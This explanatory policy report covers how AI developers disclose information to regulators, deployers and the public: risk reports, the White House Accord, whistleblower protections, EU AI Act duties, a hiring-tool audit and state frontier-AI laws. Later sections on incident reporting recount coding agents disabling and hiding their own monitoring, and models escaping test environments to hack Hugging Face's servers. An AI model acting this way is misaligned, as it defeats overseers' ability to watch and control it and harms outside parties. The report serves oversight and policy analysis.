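Outsiders can experiment with a released model, but they depend almost entirely on the developer for information about an internal one. The August report covers Model 2, which Anthropic considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and does not plan to release. In one of its tests, models had to diagnose problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of them, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. Outsiders could not have produced these figures because they have access to neither the model nor the problems.

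Anthropic's policy requires a risk report to cover an unreleased model only if the company determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company makes this determination between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so its staff may use a model for weeks before outsiders can read about it.

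Anthropic reviews models before using them internally, but this review is much shorter than the one for a risk report, consists mostly of discussions among key staff, and relies largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recommends a stricter rule. Whenever a developer started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a risk report arguing why that model is safe to deploy.

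### The White House Accord

Anthropic designed its own procedures, and other companies can choose differently. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an attempt to get the largest American developers to adopt the same basic structure. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the two-page document on September 29, 2026.

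The Accord has four layers of control but set no dates for them. In December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Layer | Its job | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
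| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

A company could meet the December deadlines without its auditor having checked anything. The minimum standards are due a month after the auditor's appointment, and the companies set no date for auditors to finish their work. The board commitment is also weakly worded. Each company only "will aim" to have its committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

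The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the Accord, though it risks embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure.

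The committee could still make a difference inside a company. If auditors report only to the executives who run the controls, those executives can soften bad news before it reaches the board. Under the Accord, the auditors also report to independent directors. But the companies have not promised to publish those reports, so the public may learn that the committee met but little about what the auditors found.

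### Employees as a source of information

Employees sometimes know about problems that managers have left out of the official record. California and Illinois have passed laws that protect some of these employees when they speak up and also require developers to publish safety frameworks.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. An employee who faces retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to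 her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

The Illinois law, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar protections, summarised in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers must offer an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and inform officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone the report implicates. Employees can also use a hotline run by the attorney general. However, individuals cannot sue under this law, so they would have to rely on the state or on other laws.

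Both laws are narrow. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, through a single incident of certain kinds, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who discovered that a hiring tool marked down applicants with career gaps would have to look for protection elsewhere, such as in employment law.

Companies can offer more than the law requires. Anthropic's policy lets staff choose who receives their anonymous reports, and the options include at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, one of the options must be a board member. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

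A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a company has punished someone for raising concerns. On October 9, 2026, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

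The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule while doing something valuable for safety, and a company might enforce the rule more strictly against someone it finds troublesome. An outsider would need to see the messages, the rules and OpenAI's treatment of similar cases to judge between the accounts, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence. California's law may not help much if the dispute is mainly about METR, because outside evaluators are not among the recipients it lists. The researchers' complaints to managers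 could qualify, depending on what they reported.

### When the same managers control the records and the release

At Anthropic, the two executives who judge whether a risk assessment is adequate also decide what to do with the models it covers. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve. Anthropic revised the policy four times between late February and July 2026, and by the August report it had changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Thezvi accepts the first change but worries that the second covers only one route to a weapon, in which AI replaces scarce experts. There may be good reasons to revise a threshold as knowledge improves, but a finding that a model is below the threshold is weaker evidence when the company being tested can move it.

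An AI company's bad news about itself is easier to believe than its good news. Anthropic, for example, had little to gain by making up its report that filters were missing for eleven months. Thezvi was at first sceptical of risk reports but came to value them because Anthropic revealed embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet, though only on the condition that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst ones. Anthropic calls the failures it describes a "representative sample", but readers can't check this because they don't know how many others there were or how serious those were.

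The 200 or more employees who receive the full report could check whether Anthropic's redactions are misleading. If one were, and each of 200 readers independently had a 1% chance of noticing and reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If fear of dismissal cut each reader's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report would fall to about 18%. The actual probabilities are unknown, and employees' decisions are not independent, since a single dismissal can frighten all of them.

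## How information passes from developers to deployers

An AI developer's good records help an employer or a job candidate only if someone passes the information on. In the municipal recruitment case that Brännström and colleagues studied, software scored most candidates' chat interviews, but the tool's developer sent a minority to outsourced human evaluators. The employer saw the same kind of score either way. If a rejected candidate had asked whether a person or a program had judged her answers, the employer could not have told her. The developer could have told her, but she would have had little reason to contact it. An extra field on the employer's screen showing whether a person or a program had scored each interview would have solved the problem.

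### The chain of duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as "high-risk", the category to which most of the law's information duties apply. If a hiring tool runs on another company's language model, information has to pass from the model's developer to the tool's developer, then to the employer, and then to the candidate.

Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. This documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its size, the formats it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include test results, so the maker of a hiring tool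 may have to test how the model treats people writing in a second language. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The developer of the hiring tool must give the employer instructions for use. These cover the tool's purpose, its accuracy, the human oversight it needs, and any known circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they also cover how well it performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must also help the employer interpret the scores and, where relevant, collect and read the logs, the records that the tool makes automatically as it runs.

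The employer must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also monitor the tool and pass relevant information to the developer. It must report serious incidents to the developer immediately, and then to the authorities. A public body, such as a municipality, must also assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before using it.

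An employer must tell candidates when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. If a decision based on the system's output significantly affects a candidate in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she has a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only against the employer, which must therefore explain a system it did not build.

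A candidate cannot learn from general documentation how her own case was handled. For example, the municipal tool's documentation explained when an interview would go to a human evaluator, but did not identify the candidates whose interviews had gone to one.

#### When an employer becomes a developer

An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants can legally count as the developer of a high-risk system. It then needs far more information than an ordinary customer does.

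The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, sets out what the chatbot's original developer must give the employer in this situation. Where relevant, the developer must provide sufficient technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. The developer is exempt from all of this if it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use might be enough for the exemption, and the employer would then have to meet a developer's duties with only the information a customer gets.

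The law requires the maker of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or component for it to agree in writing on what information, access and help the supplier will provide. The amendment adds fines for breaking these rules. It exempts free, open-source components other than general-purpose models.

### Which duties apply now

The amendment, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed most of the duties that would help job candidates. According to the National Law Review, the later date for stand-alone high-risk systems applies to AI used in employment, education and credit assessment.

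| Duty | Who must do it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Document a general-purpose model for companies that build on it | Model developer | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Make sure people know they are talking to an AI system | Developer of the chat tool | August 2, 2026 |
| Supply instructions for use | Developer of the hiring tool | December 2, 2027 |
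| Keep logs, monitor the tool and report problems | Employer | December 2, 2027 |
| Tell candidates about the high-risk system | Employer | December 2, 2027 |
| Explain the system's role in a decision on request | Employer | Formally August 2, 2026, but see below |

The amendment did not move the start date of the right to an explanation, but the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. A candidate who relied on the right before then would probably face an argument about whether it had any effect yet. She may be able to use the EU's data protection law instead. It gives people access to their personal data and, for certain fully automated decisions, to meaningful information about the logic involved.

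Employers and developers already have to support their staff's AI literacy, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Under an amendment, they no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level.

Even after December 2027, many hiring tools could remain outside the rules. A developer that sold at least one copy of a high-risk system before that date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The exemption also covers customers who use the system. A private employer could therefore buy one of these tools in 2029 and have no right under the Act to instructions for use. Exempt systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030.

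How much this matters depends on how often hiring tools change. A developer that replaces the underlying language model every few months may soon make a significant change, though it will have a reason to argue that the change isn't significant.

### The model documentation form

Developers must already document their general-purpose models, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, includes a standard form for doing so. The form asks for general details about the model and its developer, the model's design, distribution and licensing, its intended and prohibited uses, the training process and data, and the amount of computing power and energy used.

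Each entry specifies whether it is for the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), national authorities, or companies that build on the model. These companies receive the information they need to connect the model to their products, the permitted uses, and a description of the type, origin and selection of the data. Figures for energy and training computation are for authorities, which must request them.

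Developers that sign the code promise to publish contact details for requests and to keep the form up to date. If a company building on a model needs more information to understand the model or meet its own legal duties, the developer should normally reply within 14 days. The developer also keeps earlier versions of the form for ten years after the model's release, which could help if a candidate disputes a decision made with an older model.

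Signatories don't have to publish the completed form, although the code encourages them to consider it. The form isn't intended for employers that buy a finished hiring tool, so they depend on the tool's developer to pass on anything important.

The European Union notes in the amendment that following the code does not create a presumption that a company complies with the law, although companies can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A developer that doesn't sign the code must still provide the documentation, but can choose another format.

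### Questions as paths through a network

A completed form can still leave out a fact that somebody needs. Brännström and colleagues offer a way to find such gaps before an organisation starts using a tool. They draw the whole decision process as a network of *sites* and *channels*. A site is something that holds information, such as a CV, an interview answer or a score. A channel is a step that turns information at one or more sites into information at others, such as a recruiter grading a CV or a model scoring an answer.

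The coarsest drawing shows the recruitment tool as a single channel that turns candidates into scored candidates. A more detailed drawing splits this channel into filtering, interviewing and scoring to show how the tool does this, and those steps can be split again to show more.

The next step is to write a question as a set of possible answers. Let *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on be the sets of networks in which each answer would be true, and let *P* be the set of networks that fit what the analyst knows about the system. The system settles the question if *P* lies entirely inside exactly one of the answer sets. If *P* rules out some answers but leaves several, the system settles the question only partly.

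Three questions about the municipal tool show the difference:

- **Does the CV affect the interview score?** No channel leads from the CV to the score, so the answer is no.
- **Did software score this candidate?** Four kinds of scoring lead to the final result: fixed rules, analysis of free text, a competence model and a human evaluator. The network leaves the question open, and somebody has to look at the record of her particular case.
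- **How does the free-text scoring work?** The network shows a channel with nothing inside it. A more detailed description might help, but if the channel is an opaque model, there may be little more structure to describe.

A candidate might also ask whether a different answer would have scored higher. Finding out requires running the scoring step again with the new answer, which the candidate usually can't do.

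The last part of the framework is the *role*, such as candidate or recruiter. Each role has a set of legitimate questions, some knowledge of how the network fits together, and access to some of the values that pass through it. A recruiter needs both the knowledge and the access. One who can see every score but doesn't know that humans produced some of them will misread those scores, and one who knows only how the network fits together can't say what happened to any candidate.

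Under the framework, partial access may not be enough to explain a result. Suppose a candidate can see six scores that appear to feed into her total, but another path to the total is hidden from her. She cannot conclude that the six scores produced the total, because the hidden path might have overridden them. The framework therefore treats the scores as side effects and leaves open the question of what produced her total.

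### The municipality's recruitment tool

The municipality was considering the tool but had not yet started using it. The assessment drew on more than ten hours of interviews with the municipality's recruiters, hiring managers and technical staff and with the developer's representatives, as well as documents from both organisations.

To fill senior posts, a recruiter and a hiring manager each graded the CVs on a four-point scale, then met to choose a shortlist. Personality tests, interviews and reference checks followed. Nobody formally recorded the reasons for the shortlisting choices.

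Brännström and colleagues considered three ways to add the tool. It could take applications and filter out anyone who lacked a mandatory qualification, leaving staff to assess the rest. It could replace the separate grades, so that the shortlisting meeting worked from the tool's ranking. Or it could replace the meeting as well, so that only candidates above a cut-off went on to the later stages.

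They then judged whether people in five roles could answer 24 questions under each arrangement. Four of the questions show how the results varied:

| Question | Existing process | Tool takes applications | Tool's ranking goes to the meeting | Tool's ranking replaces the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate: was I hired, and at what step did I drop out? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly above the cut-off, no below it |
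| HR manager: can I trace where personal data goes? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Appeals assessor: do the records show that staff followed the procedure? | No | No | Partly | Partly |

Using the tool only to take applications changed none of the 24 ratings. Sending its ranking to the meeting made at least 13 questions harder to answer, even though the tool was the same. Staff would no longer have read and graded the candidates before the meeting. Accepting the ranking would take no effort, while challenging it would mean going through each candidate's detailed scores.

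At least two questions became easier to answer. The tool keeps some records, while the old meeting kept almost none, so an appeals assessor would have more information than before. Anyone comparing the two who assumed the human process was transparent would have missed this improvement.

#### Answers split between two organisations

Some questions could be answered only by combining the developer's information with the employer's. Brännström and colleagues imagine an appeal by a candidate who gave hostile replies to two early questions and excellent replies to the next 16, but got low scores throughout. The assessor can tell from the answers and scores that something looks wrong, but doesn't know whether software or a person did the scoring.

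The software scored each answer separately, while human evaluators took earlier answers into account. A human evaluator might have let the hostile replies influence how they scored every later answer. If software produced the same pattern, the assessor would have more reason to suspect a technical fault. The developer knew whether software or a person had scored the interview, but no channel carried that information to the assessor.

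The candidate would be even less likely to work this out. The tool collected her answers first and then scored them in a separate process, but she had chatted with what seemed to be a single AI interviewer. She might well assume that it had judged her during the conversation, so she would not know to ask about a human evaluator.

After the assessment, the municipality introduced routines for recording informal decisions, and the developer had to disclose which candidates the human evaluators had scored. Each change helped people in several roles. The AI Act's logging duty would not alone have led to the routines for recording informal decisions, because it covers events in the AI system, not what people say in meetings. An employer that has to explain the main elements of a decision would still have good reason to write them down.

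The ratings deserve some caution because they are the researchers' own judgements about one municipality and compare arrangements that were still hypothetical. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm that carried out the assessment. The firm was paid for the assessment but not for the research. The undisclosed human scoring is stronger evidence, since it was a specific fact about the tool and both organisations changed their practices afterwards.

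### What the method leaves out

The framework covers whether an answer exists and whether a role has access to it. By design, it does not cover whether the person would understand the answer. A candidate could receive a complete and accurate account of how the tool weighted 20 interview questions and still have no idea why she didn't get the job, but her question would count as answered under the framework.

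It also leaves out whether she can act on the answer. A recruiter may realise that a ranking is unreliable but have no authority to set it aside, and the manager who has the authority may never look at the scores. Having a person approve the tool's output does little good in that situation.

Somebody also has to decide which questions are legitimate. For the municipality, Brännström and colleagues used the responsibilities that staff described in interviews in place of a full legal analysis. They report that many organisations struggle to say what obligations they have to people once AI is involved. If nobody lists a candidate's question at the start, the analysis won't show that the question has no answer.

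Finally, the network shows how people believe the process works. If a hiring manager quietly lets friends through the shortlisting meeting, the network is missing a path, which the analyst can add only after someone finds it in evidence from actual decisions. The network also starts when people apply, so it can't show whether the job advert reached some groups and not others.

### Systems made of several agents

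The municipal tool had one developer and one prospective deployer, but a multi-agent system, in which several AI agents divide a task and exchange messages, can involve many more organisations. An employer might use one agent to find candidates, another to interview them and a third to rank them, each from a different company. The number of pairs that can exchange messages rises from three with three agents to 45 with ten. If even one agent's workings are hidden, then under the rule about hidden paths the final result may be unexplained, however well the other companies document their agents.

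Naik, Passi and colleagues (*So There's a Catch-22 Here*, 2026) interviewed 13 people who had built multi-agent systems and used them in their own work. All worked at one large technology company, eight in technical roles and five in roles such as product management and design.

Participants wanted different things from transparency. Some needed to see what information each agent had when it made a decision, because an error there could spread to the other agents. They also wanted to know what information an agent had retrieved, why it had chosen a particular tool, and what messages the agents had exchanged. One participant described the need as "an audit log of what happened". Others thought ordinary users would be better served by a summary of the system's purpose and a clear statement of what it could not do.

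A complete log may still be hard to use. One builder complained that agents "talk a lot" and produce so much information that it is hard to follow. Participants suggested displaying the messages as a group chat or a flow diagram, and letting people jump to the point where something went wrong. Naik and colleagues did not test these suggestions.

The "catch-22" in the title is about timing. One participant argued that transparency is essential if a business will depend on a multi-agent system, but that new customers first want proof that the system works. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then, the system may not have kept the log they need.

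The interviews record what a few early builders thought, not how transparent their systems were. The participants were both makers and users, so the same person often faced both the developer's and the deployer's problems. The study is therefore a poor guide to what happens when two companies have to exchange the information. It also did not include anyone like the rejected candidate.

#### Coordination transparency

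Jeremiah Bohr argues that rules designed for human decision-makers fail when important outcomes emerge from machines coordinating with one another. A control panel can then give people the impression of being in charge while the agents settle matters among themselves. His proposal, *coordination transparency*, aims to make the interactions visible and open to intervention while they are happening. It has four components, which might work like this in the hiring example:

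- **Interaction logging** keeps a record of the messages between agents, such as the interviewing agent telling the ranking agent that a candidate seemed evasive.
- **Live coordination monitoring** looks for patterns across those messages. It might reveal that the ranking agent had started to rely almost entirely on such remarks.
- **Intervention hooks** are points at which a person or program can pause or redirect the agents, for example before they send any rejections.
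- **Boundary conditions** limit what the agents may do together. One might forbid them to reject anyone whom no recruiter has looked at.

The logs would address the problem that Naik and colleagues' participants raised, and the other components would let someone act before harm occurred. But the proposal is only a theoretical framework. Logging every exchange would also collect a lot of personal information about candidates, and whoever could watch and interrupt the agents would have considerable power. If the agents came from three companies, all three would have to agree on a common record format, or at least label their messages so that someone could match the logs.

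Regulators also probably could not do much of the monitoring themselves. One reason the European Union gave for postponing its rules on high-risk systems was that member countries had been late in setting up the authorities to enforce them. The amendment that postponed the rules also calls on the Commission to give its AI Office enough money and permanent technical staff, but it does not provide the funding.

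The AI Office can order a company whose systems it supervises to provide access and explanations and to preserve data. It can also inspect the company's premises and bring in outside experts. But its exclusive authority over systems built on general-purpose models mostly applies when the model and the system come from the same company or corporate group. An employer combining agents from several companies could therefore face a mixture of national and EU supervision, with no single authority responsible for how the agents work together.

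These powers also suit investigations better than live monitoring. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system that only the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. A group of hiring agents could reject thousands of people in that time. The companies running the agents would have to do the live monitoring, and regulators would use the logs to check later whether the companies had done it properly.

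## Reports that the law requires from developers

Regulators can't request records they don't know exist, and few employ enough specialists to write detailed safety rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Three US states have settled on a compromise in which the largest developers must write, publish and follow their own safety rules, and the government gets some means of checking that they do. The laws are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315).

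*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom, called this approach "trust but verify". Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) that he had expanded SB 53 to build on it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the "evidence dilemma" behind SB 53. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may come first. The law is meant to produce that evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design the precautions and disclose their reasons for them, and public bodies check their claims.

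### What companies write and what the state can check

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which roughly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects model weights, and how it manages the risks of using models internally.

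The law lets each company decide what to promise in its framework. One developer could promise extra safeguards once a model can help a novice with a single step in making a biological weapon, while another could wait until the model can help with every step. Both would comply if they followed their published frameworks. A company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. It could therefore release a model under the new rules while readers were still judging the model by the old ones.

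Developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers need only include basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The system card, a long document that many companies already publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

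The law does less to verify developers' reports than to require them. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not make them about whether it follows its framework. In either case, the developer has a defence if it acted reasonably and in good faith. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must also report certain incidents, and the law protects some employees who report violations. The attorney general can seek civil penalties.

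None of these duties requires developers to give the state a model to test or the full assessment behind a summary. In practice, checking mostly means noticing that a document is inconsistent with another document or with something that happened.

### Three similar laws

New York and Illinois largely copied California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that California and New York require as identical, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely tracks both states' definitions and thresholds. The main differences concern deadlines, oversight and money:

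| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Public documents | Framework, and a report with each model | Same | Same, plus the findings of a yearly audit |
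| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the Illinois penalty figures. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. They probably care more about the embarrassment of a public finding than about the money.

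New York's new office may turn out to be the most important difference. It can write rules, so it could set the level of detail a framework needs without waiting for the legislature. It also has its own funding. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers must file a disclosure statement identifying themselves and, if privately or closely held, their owners, and must each pay a share of the cost of administering these filings.

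The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, has a similar statement and fee. It also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would let a researcher compare every company's results without copying them out of system cards by hand.

#### What companies may leave out

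California's law and the engrossed Illinois bill allow the same redactions. A developer may remove what it needs to in order to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The developer first decides what counts as a trade secret, and readers have little basis for disputing that decision. The five-year rule gives investigators a chance to dispute it later. If an attorney general suspects that a developer redacted an embarrassing test result, the unredacted original should still exist.

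Incident reports and summaries about internal use don't have to be made public. California exempts both from its public records law, and the Illinois bill does the same. A journalist can therefore read the framework in which a company promises to manage internal risks, but can't obtain its reports to the state on how it is managing them.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The AI Act applies to more models and has no revenue threshold. Developers must give the AI Office technical documentation on request for every general-purpose model except some open-source ones. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

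Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, a signatory sends the AI Office its safety framework and, for each model with systemic risk, a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It has to publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office therefore gets a fuller account than California's emergency office, but the public may get less information under the EU code than under California's rules.

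The Commission can also do more than an American state when a written answer is unsatisfactory. It can demand more information and, if that is not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. A developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These enforcement powers took effect only four months ago, on August 2, 2026, and much of their use may not be public. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before sending a formal request, and the Act does not require it to announce either. A company that knows a formal request is coming has good reason to answer informally, so the powers could have an effect even if there are no public cases.

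### How an incident report travels

A developer's engineers might discover that an AI agent they use for coding has switched off the software that monitors it and hidden the fact. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

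The developer first has to decide whether the event is a "critical safety incident". All three states use essentially the same definition, which has four branches:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
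- a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last branch is the only one that does not require actual harm, and it excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The coding agent's episode would have to meet every condition in this branch. Hiding the change looks like deception, and nobody was running a test. But the company must also judge whether the episode made a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage materially more likely. It could sincerely conclude that the episode did not, because the agent had no access to anything dangerous.

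If the company decides that the incident counts, the deadline for reporting it depends on the state. California allows 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident. The Illinois bill allows 72 hours from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. In California, a company that spends three weeks debating whether an event qualifies might argue that it had not yet discovered an incident. The Illinois wording makes that argument harder. Both states' rules give a developer 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

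Signatories of the EU code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They may therefore have to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if it hurt no one.

The report can be short. On California's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer does not have to give the cause, the logs or the repair, though it may file an amended report when it learns more. Members of the public can also file reports, but the state has to review only developers' reports.

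Officials may pass a report on to other parts of government. The public gets anonymised totals, which California is due to start publishing in 2027. Illinois would start by 2029 under its engrossed bill. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials will have trouble writing anything informative without revealing which company it concerns.

Other developers have no right to hear about the incident. If the agent found a trick that would also work on a rival's monitoring software, the rival would learn of it only if the developer shared it, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum's private exchange, or if an official chose to warn the rival.

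#### The hack that did not count

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and breaking into another company does not in itself deceive the developer.

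The public heard about the hack because OpenAI announced it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that none of them triggered the law. California's government now counts dozens of cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The public therefore learned about the most informative events of the law's first year through voluntary disclosures.

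OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Because the proposal does not require deaths or a minimum amount of damage, it would cover another incident like the one at Hugging Face. It would not clearly cover an agent that disabled its own developer's monitoring but never touched anyone else's systems.

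### Other ways to collect incidents

US aviation has addressed the same problem since 1976 by letting pilots send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For example, a pilot who misheard an altitude and nearly hit another plane can describe exactly how it happened, and NASA cannot punish her. Its analysts remove identifying details, warn anyone who can fix an urgent hazard, and add the report to a database that other pilots and manufacturers can search. If she files within ten days, the FAA will usually waive its penalty for an unintentional violation that involved no crime or accident.

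Compared with SB 53, this system collects reports of events that almost caused harm, and it shares the lessons with people who might make the same mistake. Its weakness is that reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports about one airport may reflect more danger there or just pilots reporting more conscientiously.

Aviation's confidential reporting would also be hard to copy for frontier AI. Removing a pilot's name protects her because thousands of others fly similar planes. If a report described a frontier model escaping from a cybersecurity test, readers could narrow its source down to a handful of companies. Confidential reporting might work better for individual engineers, or for organisations that deploy AI, which far outnumber the companies that develop frontier models.

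The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in 2025, sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, such as the kind of harm, its severity and who suffered it, so that countries can combine their records. Answers to California's four questions would cover only a few of these criteria. But the framework is only a format. It does not require anyone to report, and it includes no check on whether reports are true.

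The AI Incident Database is open to everyone. Volunteers and editors collect reports of harm from AI systems, mostly news stories, group those about the same event and publish them. The database covers discrimination, fraud and wrongful arrests as well as disasters, so it is the only one of these reporting systems in which a biased hiring tool would plainly belong. It misses events that outsiders have not noticed, such as rejections that job candidates cannot tell are unfair, or a model's escape from its developer's control that the developer does not disclose.

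### The first year of SB 53

By the end of SB 53's first year, companies had published safety frameworks and a series of model reports under the law. It is harder to know how many incident reports and internal-use summaries they have filed, because these are exempt from public records requests. Outsiders have used the public documents to hold OpenAI to what it said it would do.

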